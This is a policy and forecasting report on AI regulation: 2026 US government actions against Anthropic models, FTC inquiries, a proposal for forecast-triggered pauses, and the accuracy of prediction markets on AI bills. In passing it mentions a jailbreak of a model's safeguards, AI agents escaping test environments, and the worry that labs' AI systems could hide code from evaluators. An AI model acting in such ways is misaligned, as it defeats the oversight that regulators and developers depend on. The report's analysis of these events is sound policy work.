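The chemical industry's Responsible Care codes did not prevent regulation. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make chemical plants list their hazards, consider how a catastrophe might happen and write prevention plans. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, point out that these duties had much in common with Responsible Care. The industry may have shown Congress that such planning was practical. But it was writing its codes around the time Congress was debating the amendments, and both were responding to the danger of another Bhopal, so the timing doesn't show which influenced the other.

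The evidence of a bargain is clearer in Massachusetts. In the late 1980s an environmental group seemed likely to win a law banning or phasing out many toxic chemicals. To prevent this, industry negotiated a law that required companies to study their use of the chemicals and write plans to reduce it, but not to follow the plans. Legislators approved it unanimously. A forecaster who asked only whether Massachusetts would regulate toxic chemicals would have missed that industry had secured a milder law.

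California's AI legislation followed a similar path. After SB 1047 was vetoed, the state passed the milder SB 53, which requires safety frameworks that most of the largest labs already had. The labs' voluntary policies made a disclosure law easier to write and accept, but probably weakened the case for a stricter one.

A lab's restraint can also lead to regulation by revealing a danger. Companies seldom give up sales without a reason, so withholding a model is a more believable warning than a speech about risk. If governments are reacting to that warning, they will probably respond soon after the lab's announcement and focus on the danger it revealed. When lawmakers instead use a lab's decision as a template, the effect takes longer and shows up in the law's wording.

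### Mythos, Fable and the June directive

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos, its model with unusual cyber capabilities, from the public. Bullock thought Mythos had made the White House take AI risks more seriously. But the government did not restrict Anthropic's models until June, after the company released Fable 5, a version meant to give ordinary customers the abilities of Mythos.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those who work for Anthropic. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented, so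 forecasters had no past cases to calculate a base rate from.

The timing suggests that the release of Fable was a more immediate cause of Commerce's order than the withholding of Mythos. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce acted after Amazon and other companies warned that users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic had tested those safeguards with the US government before the release, but this did not prevent the order.

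Anthropic's earlier restraint may still have made the jailbreak seem more serious. Anthropic said the suspected jailbreak mainly involved asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work. If so, the capabilities shown in the jailbreak don't explain why officials singled out Fable. Officials may have worried more about what else a jailbreak could unlock, since Anthropic itself had treated Mythos as too risky for general release. This is plausible, but the directive gave no details of the security concern that could confirm it.

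Politics is a rival explanation. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, relations had broken down after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" and that Anthropic was suing the Pentagon. Hostility could have made officials quicker to believe a warning about Fable, but it explains less well why they restored access so soon.

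On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. Engadget reports that around 100 organizations regained access. On 30 June, 18 days after the restrictions began, the Commerce Department lifted them for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, following a review described in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

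Lutnick told Anthropic that he was lifting the ban on Fable because the company had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Engadget. A voluntary commitment therefore replaced a binding order. Maxwell and colleagues describe the same bargain with the moves in the opposite order. Here, the government restricted the company first, and the company then offered enough to end the restriction.

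The episode's effects may outlast the order. In a post quoted by Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Commerce had in effect acted as a licensing agency, though Congress had passed no licensing law. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls, with consequences for other developers and their customers. Labs now have a reason to seek informal approval before a release, even when no rule requires it.

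How a forecasting question about the episode resolved would have depended heavily on its wording. "Will the US restrict access to a frontier model in 2026?" would resolve Yes. "Will the US ban a frontier model?" is harder to resolve, because the order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut out everyone else too in order to comply. A question about whether the controls would still be in force at year's end would resolve No, unless Commerce brought them back.

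### What the 2026 incidents produced

From July onward, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed escapes and break-ins that revealed dangers without the labs intending any restraint. These incidents led to several official inquiries. On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating both labs and other AI companies. CBS News reported in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* that the commission had opened the investigation that summer. Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. If that is right, the disclosure could have widened the investigation but not started it.

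Two weeks later the FTC sent both labs civil subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each was more than 50 pages long and demanded records on incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* also reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had suggested developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests then hack someone.

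Forecasters can easily count too many responses to the incidents. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* mentions the subpoenas together with a lawsuit that eight state attorneys general had filed against OpenAI the day before. But according to a headline in The News International, that suit concerns young people's safety and mental health on ChatGPT, so the states would probably have sued even if no agent had ever left its test environment.

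In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, Axios reported. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

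The accord looks like an attempt to replace regulation, with the government as a partner. Trump had resisted calls to slow AI down, and signing a voluntary agreement let him respond to the incidents without a new law. The commission still sent its subpoenas about two weeks after the signing, even though Ferguson also belongs to the president's new AI task force.

None of these responses had produced a new binding safety rule for AI developers by early December. The subpoenas are binding, but they only require two companies to hand over information. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported on 1 October that the commission had not said whether it had found any violation. A settlement could still impose duties on a company without a new statute, so a question about "binding rules" should specify whether settlements count.

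Congress was moving slowly toward regulation. The redraft of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting, and Democrats planned to examine how fully AI companies disclose safety incidents. Lau and colleagues also describe a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, with more than two dozen members from both parties. The caucus intends to assess the causes of AI failures quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. If it works as planned, the next serious incident may lead to a bill sooner than the 2026 incidents did.

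In terms of the Maxwell model, the election made it easier to campaign for a law by putting members who already wanted one in charge of committees. Labs should then have offered more restraint, unless they had decided a law was coming anyway. OpenAI announced its outside assessments on 16 November, less than two weeks after the vote, but Altman had promised them in September, so the timing is weak evidence that the election had any effect.

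### Does a lab's support help a bill pass?

Labs' positions on bills seem like useful evidence for a forecaster, because companies can lobby legislators and governors. The record is short and mixed:

| Bill or proposal | Positions of labs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | OpenAI opposed it; Anthropic gave qualified support after amendments | Passed the legislature, then vetoed |
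| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Anthropic endorsed it shortly before the final vote | Became law |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | OpenAI and Anthropic testified for it | Became law |
| Mandatory national rules (2026) | OpenAI called for them in September | No federal law by early December |

SB 1047 shows that legislators will pass a bill over a major lab's objections. In August 2024 Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, five days before the legislature's final vote, when the bill already had a good chance of passing whatever Anthropic said.

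A lab may therefore support a bill because it is likely to pass, and that support can also improve the bill's chances. A company gains little by opposing a bill that is about to pass, and may win changes by negotiating. Its endorsement can still help once the bill reaches the governor, because a governor who worries about driving away the AI industry can point to a lab that accepts the bill. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, which is consistent with this, but SB 53 was also much milder.

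How much a lab's endorsement of a bill should change a forecast depends on what the forecaster already knows. Suppose a new bill has a 50% chance of passing, and the lab endorses 60% of the bills that go on to pass and 20% of those that fail. Its endorsement should raise the forecast to 75%. Now suppose the bill is one vote from final passage and has a 90% chance. If the lab endorses 60% of such bills that pass and 50% of those that fail, its endorsement should raise the forecast only to about 92%, because the forecaster had already learned most of the same information from the bill's progress. These rates are invented, since four cases are far too few to estimate them.

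A lab's support for an idea is weaker evidence than its support for the text of a bill. OpenAI's call for mandatory national rules, reported by Reuters on 9 September 2026, did not commit the company to any particular bill. OpenAI might, for example, support a federal ceiling and oppose the floor that Trahan now prefers. In its statement objecting to the June directive, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute. A bill creating that power would start with Anthropic's support in principle, but the company might still fight over who decides what is unsafe.

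Some proposals would directly reward labs for accepting oversight. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would give developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries if a state-licensed private body had certified their models. A lab might support such a bill for the legal protection, so its endorsement would be weak evidence of whether it expects the certification to be strict.

### Fixing the response in advance

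A law could also specify in advance what happens when a lab's models become dangerous. In June, the economist Abaluck (2026) proposed in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* that forecasts should trigger the response. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasting models with read-only access to every leading lab's code, training runs and research notes. For each lab, these models would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the lab continued as planned.

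If the estimate crossed a set threshold, the lab would have to stop developing its most advanced models while people carried out a detailed audit. It could resume only after the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period. Many existing proposals take effect only after a model has shown a dangerous ability. Abaluck argues that this may be too late, or that tests may measure the wrong ability.

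Each forecast would need criteria as exact as those of a prediction market. In one of Abaluck's examples, the condition is that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. The event being forecast is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least one million people by June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause. Because such disasters are rare, Abaluck would first test the forecasting models on more common events, such as the dates of model releases and smaller security failures. He would also include estimates from skilled human forecasters until the models proved as accurate.

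The rule would reward a lab for lowering its forecast risk, since that would keep it running. A lab could do this by improving safety, but also by hiding information, such as by keeping worrying results out of its research notes or discouraging staff from running tests that might produce them. Abaluck proposes audits, heavy fines, loss of permission to train models and criminal penalties for deliberate concealment. Punishing a lab for not running a test would be much harder, so the rule would also need to require certain tests. Labs' AI systems might also hide code from the evaluators, and Abaluck thinks nobody can entirely prevent this.

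Labs reasonably worry about secrecy, since an evaluator built on Anthropic's model might be reading OpenAI's code. Abaluck would run the evaluators in secure environments with no outgoing connection. The evaluators would release only probabilities, plus sealed explanations for the regulator. That would protect trade secrets, but the public would see a probability that could stop a company's work and not the reasons behind that probability.

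How the rule combined risks would also affect labs' incentives. One option Abaluck mentions is to use the highest single risk. Suppose a lab faces five independent risks of 2% each. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, but the lab would be rated at 2%, the same as a lab with a single 2% risk. Reducing four of the risks wouldn't improve its rating unless it also reduced the fifth, so the rule would give it no reason to do so.

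Abaluck does not specify the threshold, saying only that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would clearly require immediate action. He also acknowledges that because the forecasts are conditional, they would not show which response works best.

A fixed trigger would make some government decisions easier to forecast. Before the June directive, an outsider had to guess how officials would react to a jailbreak. Under Abaluck's rule, she would mainly need to estimate whether the official forecast would cross a published threshold. But labs would make the same estimate and change their plans to stay below the threshold. A long period without a forced pause could therefore mean that the rule was working, that labs had learned to hide their risks, or that the threshold was too high to matter.

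## How well have prediction markets and forecasting platforms anticipated AI governance decisions?

Abaluck would test his forecasting models on common events before using them to stop a lab's work. Since at least 2024, prediction markets and forecasting platforms have given odds on whether AI laws will pass, and enough of those laws have now passed or failed to test the forecasts in a similar way. The record is mixed, and much of it comes from markets in which a dozen or so people traded play money.

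### Three state safety bills

On 20 September 2024, Governor Newsom had ten days left to act on SB 1047, which California's legislature had already passed. The 35 traders in Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* gave a 77% chance of a veto and a 23% chance of enactment, split between 17% for a signature and 6% for neither signing nor vetoing, which would also have made the bill law. A separate Manifold market on whether the bill would become law stood at 26%, and Manifold's copy of a Metaculus question at 23%. Newsom vetoed the bill nine days later, so the 26% forecast has a Brier score of 0.07 and the 23% forecasts have a score of 0.05.

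The agreement between these three prices is only mildly reassuring, because traders could profit by closing a gap between them. The prices are therefore better treated as one forecast than as three.

On Metaculus itself, 118 people forecast the bill's fate. The closing forecast in Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) was 1%, but the question stayed open until the day after the veto. The platform's baseline score for the crowd is more useful because it covers the whole period from 6 August. Metaculus calculates this score as a time average of:

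100 × (log₂ p + 1)

Here p is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. A constant 50% forecast earns 0, and complete certainty in the correct outcome earns 100. The crowd earned 19.9, the same score a forecaster would get by giving the bill a 43% chance throughout. Forecasters must therefore have been fairly unsure for much of the summer.

The next California forecast was much worse. Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* stood at 51% on 31 January 2025, 47% on 8 June, and 52% on 13 September, the day the legislature gave SB 53 its final vote. It resolved Yes on 4 October, after Newsom had signed the bill. The 52% forecast scores 0.23, barely better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

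Traders had good reason to set a higher probability, since governors sign most AI bills that reach them. Inconsistent resolution criteria may have deterred them, because one sentence accepted any law on "AI safety or AI regulation" while another required a bill mainly about AI safety. A simpler explanation is lack of interest. Total trading in the market rose by only 210 units of play money between January and mid-September, from 1,097 to 1,307.

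Manifold's forecast on a New York safety law was 25% in January, 24% in June and 63% in September. Good Judgment Open, a forecasting platform without betting, opened a question naming New York's bill, *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025), on 28 November. The crowd's forecast soon rose by almost 28 points in a day, to 59%, though a jump that large on a new question may reflect a few new forecasters as much as any news. Governor Hochul signed the act in December.

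| Question | Date of forecast | Forecast | Forecasters | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 becomes law (Manifold) | 20 Sept 2024 | 26% | Not shown | No | 0.07 |
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047 (Manifold) | 20 Sept 2024 | 77% | 35 | Yes | 0.05 |
| California AI safety law in 2025 (Manifold) | 31 Jan 2025 | 51% | 10 | Yes | 0.24 |
| Same question (Manifold) | 8 June 2025 | 47% | 12 | Yes | 0.28 |
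| Same question (Manifold) | 13 Sept 2025 | 52% | 13 | Yes | 0.23 |
| New York AI safety law in 2025 (Manifold) | 8 June 2025 | 24% | Not shown | Yes, if the RAISE Act counts | 0.58 |
| Same question (Manifold) | 13 Sept 2025 | 63% | Not shown | Yes, if the RAISE Act counts | 0.14 |
| RAISE Act becomes law by 7 Feb 2026 (Good Judgment Open) | Soon after 28 Nov 2025 | 59% | Not shown | Yes | 0.17 |

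On average, the crowds' forecasts for SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act scored better than a simple base rate would have. By the earlier estimate, a bill that has passed both chambers has about a 90% chance of becoming law. Forecasting 90% for each bill would have scored 0.81, 0.01 and 0.01, an average of 0.28 (lower is better). The crowds' forecasts of 26%, 52% and 59% scored an average of 0.16.

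The crowds beat the rule only because of SB 1047, where they could consider Newsom's public doubts. If he had signed that bill, the crowds would have averaged 0.32 and the rule 0.01. Three bills are too few to show which method is better, but they suggest starting from the 90% rate and moving far from it only when the governor has given a reason to.

### Congress and the courts

Federal forecasts look better, mostly because Congress passed so little. In January 2025, four forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* gave a 5% chance of a law before 2026. The forecast was still 5% in the middle of the year, with 126 forecasters. A 5% forecast scores 0.0025 when the answer is No, but anybody who expected Congress to do nothing would have scored about as well.

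Polymarket ran a similar contract for 2025, which attracted 499 traders and $110,000, according to the trade tracker Struct. Its last trades implied a 0.1% chance of a law. One trader spent $918 on No contracts for a possible profit of about a dollar. Prices that late show only that there was little time left for a law to pass.

Much of the evidence on the proposed moratorium on state AI laws is also of little use because of its timing. The Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill on 1 July 2025 (Tene, 2025, *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*). Metaculus had opened its question only the day before, and its 0.1% forecast came after the vote. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) opened on 6 June and gave a 3% chance. That forecast had been stable for a month, so it also came after the vote.

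Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025) drew more interest, with 61 traders and 120,000 units of play money. One trader argued for No because the provision would have to get around the Byrd rule, which keeps non-budget matters out of budget reconciliation bills. The Senate's near-unanimous vote against the provision suggests that it failed mainly for lack of political support. A trader who bet correctly because of the procedural argument could therefore give procedure too much weight in later forecasts.

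A more informative test comes from April 2025, when 18 traders in Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* priced six kinds of federal law that might pass by 3 January 2027:

| Kind of law | Price |
|---|---|
| Restrictions on deepfakes of real people | 77% |
| Restrictions on pornographic deepfakes | 75% |
| Different rules for different categories of AI risk | 48% |
| More liability for harm caused by AI | 47% |
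| Limits on training with copyrighted material | 19% |
| Restrictions on models above a certain size | 13% |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed the following month, appears to satisfy the first two. If Congress passes none of the others by the deadline, the six forecasts will average 0.10. The traders ranked the subjects sensibly, but 48% and 47% were very high given that the previous Congress had passed no AI laws.

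Preemption prices fell after Trump's order of December 2025. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* stood at 38% on 24 November, with six traders, and at 24% four months later, with 13. Part of the fall was due to the calendar. If the chance of a law is the same each day, a 38% chance over 405 days becomes a 29% chance once only 285 days remain:

1 − 0.62^(285/405) = 0.29

News therefore explains at most about five points of the fall, and a single trader could move a market this small by that much. The order might have lowered the price by giving Congress less reason to act, but the price might also have fallen because Congress had just left preemption out of the defense bill.

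The forecast probability of a federal AI safety law or executive order in 2026 also fell. One Manifold market was at 37% in early January, but only three traders had bet, 31 units in total, so this was probably never a serious estimate. A second Manifold market with the same wording and 34 traders was at 26% in May, and Metaculus, with many more forecasters, was at 21% by late July.

The boldest forecast about the courts concerned California's SB 53. Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025) asked whether a court would block any part of the law. On 13 February 2026 the crowd's forecast was 72%, up 13 points in a month. For that to happen, someone had to sue and a judge had to act within eight months, or the parties had to reach a settlement that stopped enforcement. If the lawsuit and the ruling each had an 80% chance, the chance of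 both would be 64%. But courts can act quickly, as they later did in Colorado, where a judge suspended enforcement 18 days after xAI sued. The 72% forecast scores 0.08 if a court blocked part of the law by the deadline and 0.52 if none did.

None of these questions covers a lab's pause or the EU's delay of its high-risk rules, so the scores show little about how well crowds anticipate decisions by companies or European governments.

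### Did linked prices move together?

Between 8 June and 13 September 2025, New York's price on Manifold rose by 39 points and California's by five. Traders may have seen little connection between the two states' decisions. If they had thought New York's decision affected California's, news about one should have moved both prices.

The prices can't support that conclusion. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act within days of the June reading, which is enough to explain the rise there. In the California market, traders added only 100 units of play money in those three months. The price may have stayed flat because traders expected no effect from New York, or because almost none of them were paying attention to the market.

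Prices on another Manifold question suggest that traders neglected it. The question, whether the US or California would require licenses to train large AI models before 2026, stood at 21% in January, June and September. If the daily chance were constant, the price should have fallen from 21% in late January to about 7% by mid-September, when only 109 of the original 334 days remained. Traders who don't adjust a price as the deadline approaches probably won't adjust it for what another state's legislature does either.

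A forecast can also fall because less time remains before the deadline, which can look like a response to news. The forecast probability that the US would regulate AI development by the end of 2025 fell from 41% in January to 15% in September. Having less time left would alone have lowered it to about 16%, so the drop need not reflect the Senate's vote in July or progress on the state bills.

Three readings are too few to calculate a meaningful correlation. They give only two changes for each state. California went down four points and then up five, while New York went down one and then up 39. The correlation between these changes is exactly 1, but any two pairs of unequal changes give either 1 or −1. To have a good chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, a researcher would need about 85 pairs of changes, or more than a year and a half of weekly prices from actively traded markets.

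Even then, prices that moved together could be responding to the same incident or election. A thin market shows only that a few people were willing to bet at a given probability on a certain date, so its price doesn't reflect the pooled knowledge of a crowd. The price is still useful when one of those people has studied the bill and explains the bet.

### What larger political markets show

There are too few AI markets to measure their calibration, so the best evidence comes from elections, which have thousands of contracts. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compared markets with poll-based models. In the national presidential race, every market-based forecaster was more accurate than every poll-based model. Kalshi also beat all the models in the state and Senate races.

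The exceptions matter more for AI laws. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days and attracted little money, were less accurate. The study also calculated that a trader who bet on the polling site FiveThirtyEight's probabilities for control of the House would have made 32 cents per dollar against Kalshi and 40 cents against Polymarket. Even a popular market can therefore leave a large error uncorrected.

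*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) analyzed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. It found that prices in political markets stay too close to 50%, so likely events happen more often than their prices imply and unlikely ones less often. On Kalshi, this bias was stronger for large political trades.

A forecaster can correct for this by raising the odds to a power above 1. With an illustrative power of 1.3, a price of 70% has its odds raised from 2.33 to 3.0, which gives a corrected probability of 75%. The 24% price for federal preemption would fall to 18%. The right power for AI laws is unknown, since most of the political contracts were about other things, but the study is a reason to distrust middling prices on old, quiet markets.

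Kalshi's prices for favorites seem to have been too high in competitive primaries in 2026, whereas *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* implies that favorites' prices are usually too low. The watchdog group Campaign for Accountability compared Kalshi's odds on the day before each of 645 primaries with the results. In races the group considered competitive, underdogs won roughly 30% more often than the odds implied (HR NEWS, 2026).

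Both findings could be right, because primaries have unpredictable turnout and few good polls. Also, if the group chose its competitive races partly because the results were close, it would have included more upsets than a trader could have expected beforehand. HR NEWS cautions that this is a single analysis by an advocacy group.

The error may also be less serious than "30%" sounds. If underdogs priced at 10% win 13% of the time, the error adds (0.13 − 0.10)², or 0.0009, to the expected Brier score. If underdogs priced at 30% win 39% of the time, it adds 0.0081. A trader could profit from either error, but neither would matter much to most people planning for a new law.

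In August, Kalshi and Polymarket both gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, and she lost by less than half a percentage point. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, replied that 95% still left the underdog a one-in-20 chance (Fortune, 2026). He is right that one miss is weak evidence against the markets, since about five of every 100 favorites at 95% should lose if the odds are accurate. But he could say the same of any single miss, so testing the odds requires checking the results of all races with similar odds, as Campaign for Accountability tried to do.

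A market can also pick the right winner and still forecast badly. NOTUS's *Political Operatives Warn Campaigns* describes the Michigan Senate primary, in which Polymarket traders gave Abdul El-Sayed more than a 98% chance of winning. He won by less than one point, while traders in a related market had expected a margin of at least 15. The polls were wrong in the same way, so traders had apparently added little to them.

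The markets did better at forecasting the November midterms. A week beforehand, Kalshi's traders gave Democrats a 68% chance of winning both chambers, according to The Daily Beast's *Bettors Make Bold Prediction Ahead of Election Day*. That forecast scores 0.10, compared with 0.49 for Kalshi's 30% at the start of the year. A forecaster working on federal preemption should have followed these prices, because the election changed what Congress was likely to pass and the markets on it were far bigger than any on AI laws. Traders had bet $73.3 million on Kalshi's market for control of Congress, over 600 times the amount in Polymarket's contract on a 2025 AI safety law.

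But most markets on congressional races are small too. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) examined 7,466 markets on the year's congressional races and found that 87% held under $10,000, so $110,000 on an AI law was a lot by comparison. It also found that ten accounts made up 17% of all the congressional betting on Polymarket.

The number of trades can make a market look busier than it is. Polymarket's contract on whether Trump would create a federal review of new AI models by 30 June 2026 had 3,662 transactions, but only 180 people traded it and the total volume was $42,000, or about $11 per transaction. Struct recorded a price of 25 cents for the contract in early June, when two accounts were repeatedly trading about a dollar's worth of contracts.

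### When the wording decides

Traders can forecast events correctly and still lose because of a question's wording. On 8 June 2025, traders on Manifold put the chance that Texas's HB 1709, known as TRAIGA, would become law that year at 3%. Two weeks later, Governor Greg Abbott signed a narrower version of TRAIGA, HB 149. The 3% was a good forecast for HB 1709, but it would have badly misled anyone who wanted to know whether Texas would pass an AI law.

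Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* (2025) shows how a market's criteria can change while people are betting. The question was originally about a ban on state AI rules, but senators rewrote the ban as a condition for federal money. The market's creator then decided that a penalty harsh enough to amount to a ban would count. A penalty of $500 million per state would not be enough, while $40 billion might be. This left the most relevant amounts unclear, such as Virginia's whole broadband allocation of $1.48 billion, so the market's 100 traders were betting partly on the creator's judgment. On 1 July, the creator reopened the question of how to resolve the market, even though the Senate had removed the moratorium.

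Manifold's *SOAI#10* also depends on judgment, because it resolves according to how State of AI's annual report grades its own prediction of an unconstitutional order against state AI laws. If the report gives no grade by the end of 2026, the market's creator will ask Anthropic's best model to decide. In April 2026, 34 traders put the chance of a Yes at 82%. But State of AI had already pointed out that the order challenges state laws in court rather than banning them, so the 82% is mainly a forecast of how generously State of AI will grade itself.

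Real-money markets have more formal procedures. At Kalshi, an employee decides whether an event meets the criteria. At Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote, and the losing voters forfeit some of their holdings to the winners. *Mantic Monday* describes how this process failed in a market on a mineral deal between the US and Ukraine. Traders who had bet on Yes pushed for a vote while Polymarket's staff were away, and the market resolved Yes even though there was no final agreement. Scott Alexander considers this the only outright failure among the disputes he reviews and blames the others on ambiguous rules.

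Such disputes can easily arise over AI governance questions. A trader on the Polymarket contract about federal reviews might have thought the Commerce Department's June directive to Anthropic was enough for a Yes, but the criteria required Trump to sign a law or take executive action that explicitly created a review process. The directive probably did not count on Metaculus' question about AI safety rules either, because it was neither a statute nor an executive order. Forecasters who expected the government to restrict a model were right, but they had little chance to show it on these questions.

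### Long waits

Traders have less reason to correct a price when the answer is years away. Manifold's question on a federal moratorium before 2030 stood at 34% with only five traders. Suppose a similar real-money contract had four years left, and a trader was sure the chance was only 25%. She could buy No for 66 cents and expect to receive 75 cents, a gain of about 14%. That is 3.2% a year, which may be less than a savings account pays. She would leave the price alone, even though she thought it was nine points too high.

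Forecasting platforms avoid this problem because forecasters don't have to tie up money, but forecasters still wait years for a score. Metaculus sometimes asks about its own forecasts, which can be scored sooner. In August 2025 its users gave a 35% chance that the federal government would require safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029. In *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025), Metaculus asked whether that forecast would rise within 11 days. The 46 forecasters gave a 30% chance that it would, and it did not, which gives a score of 0.09. Such questions reward people for predicting one another's opinions, so a crowd can score well on them and still be wrong about safety checks.

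Long-range forecasts are also checked less for consistency. Around the time Metaculus gave a 35% chance of mandatory safety checks before 2029, it gave a 72% chance that the US would pass a law before 2028 regulating powerful open-source AI more tightly than closed-source AI. The two forecasts do not strictly contradict each other, because such a law might not require safety checks. But it is hard to see why Congress would be twice as likely to pass the more specific law when it has a year less to do so.

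### People who know or decide the outcome

A few people, such as a governor's staff or the managers of a training run, often know about an AI governance decision before it becomes public. Alexander argues that insider trading is unfair to other traders but makes prices more accurate by adding hidden information. That information may reach the market very late. About 12 hours before the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize announcement, a large bet on the eventual winner raised her price from 4% to 73%, and the trader may have found a draft announcement online. A legislature deciding whether to prepare for a federal order would need more than 12 hours' notice.

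Markets are trying to keep insiders out, with partial success. NPR's *Campaign staffers keep trying to bet on races* (2026) reports that Kalshi checks its users against the campaign staff named in federal election filings. The company says it blocked dozens of staffers between May and July, but at least one person named in the filings still traded. The filings also omit many volunteers, lawyers and pollsters. AI labs publish no comparable list of the people who know about a planned pause, so screening those insiders would be even harder.

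The Los Angeles Times' *People are betting on elections in prediction markets. Congress is watching* (2026) describes an Army soldier who allegedly won more than $400,000 by betting on the secret operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A grand jury indicted him, and he has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutions like this may deter insiders, but they also remove some of the information that Alexander wants prices to reflect.

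People who can decide a market's outcome can also manipulate it. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, once ended a call with investors by reading out words that people had bet he would say. A lab would have less reason to change a major governance decision to win a bet, because pausing a training run costs far more than anyone could win in a $50,000 market. But it could easily delay an announcement by a day or avoid the word "pause", and either might change how a question is resolved.

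Published odds can also affect decisions even when no one cheats. Davina Hurt, an ethics specialist at Santa Clara University, told the Los Angeles Times that once odds influence donors, journalists and volunteers, markets become part of the election. Lobbyists could react similarly to odds on an AI bill.

Suppose a bill has a 60% chance of passing if nobody expects it to, but each 10-point rise in its published market price makes opponents work harder and cuts that chance by five points. At a price of q, the bill's chance is 60% − q/2, which equals the price only at 40%. A market that settled there would be perfectly calibrated, but a reader who took 40% as the bill's chance without that added opposition would underestimate it by 20 points.

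AI governance markets have so far been too small for this effect to be easy to detect. It would be most likely where decision-makers already act on guesses about one another. For example, Virginia's legislators shelved AI bills in 2026 without knowing which ones would cost the state its broadband money. A prominent market on that penalty could have changed their decisions, even if only six people had traded in it.

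## What do expert panels and opinion polls add?

Expert panels can cover events too far in the future for a prediction market, such as a government blocking a model's release in 2034. Few traders will tie up money for years to bet on such an event, but experts will answer a survey about it and explain their reasoning. Opinion polls measure what voters want, which helps a forecaster only if politicians act on it.

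### The AI Pathways workshop

In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, held a two-day workshop called AI Pathways. The organizers wrote four scenarios for 2030, ranging from a lasting pause in AI development to human extinction. Specialists suggested events that would push the world toward each scenario. Teams of specialists and experienced Metaculus forecasters then estimated how likely the events were. About 20 people took part, but only five or six answered each question on average. Metaculus reported the median answers and warned readers not to treat them as fully authoritative.

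Participants gave the US a 30% chance of limiting the computing power used in training runs by 2025 if a "moderate catastrophe" came first, and 10% otherwise. They repeatedly argued that a warning shot would win support for policies that had seemed too radical. They also gave an 80% chance of a moderate catastrophe by 2030, but to qualify, a disaster only had to prompt a public statement of concern from one senior official, such as a cabinet member, in any permanent member of the UN Security Council. The median probability for a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population was 2%.

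The forecasts don't quite fit together. If the yearly chance of a moderate catastrophe was constant, 80% by 2030 implies about 33% by 2025. The overall chance of limits on computing power by 2025 would then be:

0.33 × 30% + 0.67 × 10% = 17%

But participants gave only a 15% chance of such limits by 2027, even though any limits that met the earlier deadline would also meet this one. Different people may have answered the two questions. Each question also had just five or six answers, so one person's opinion could move the median by several points.

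### How the workshop's forecasts turned out

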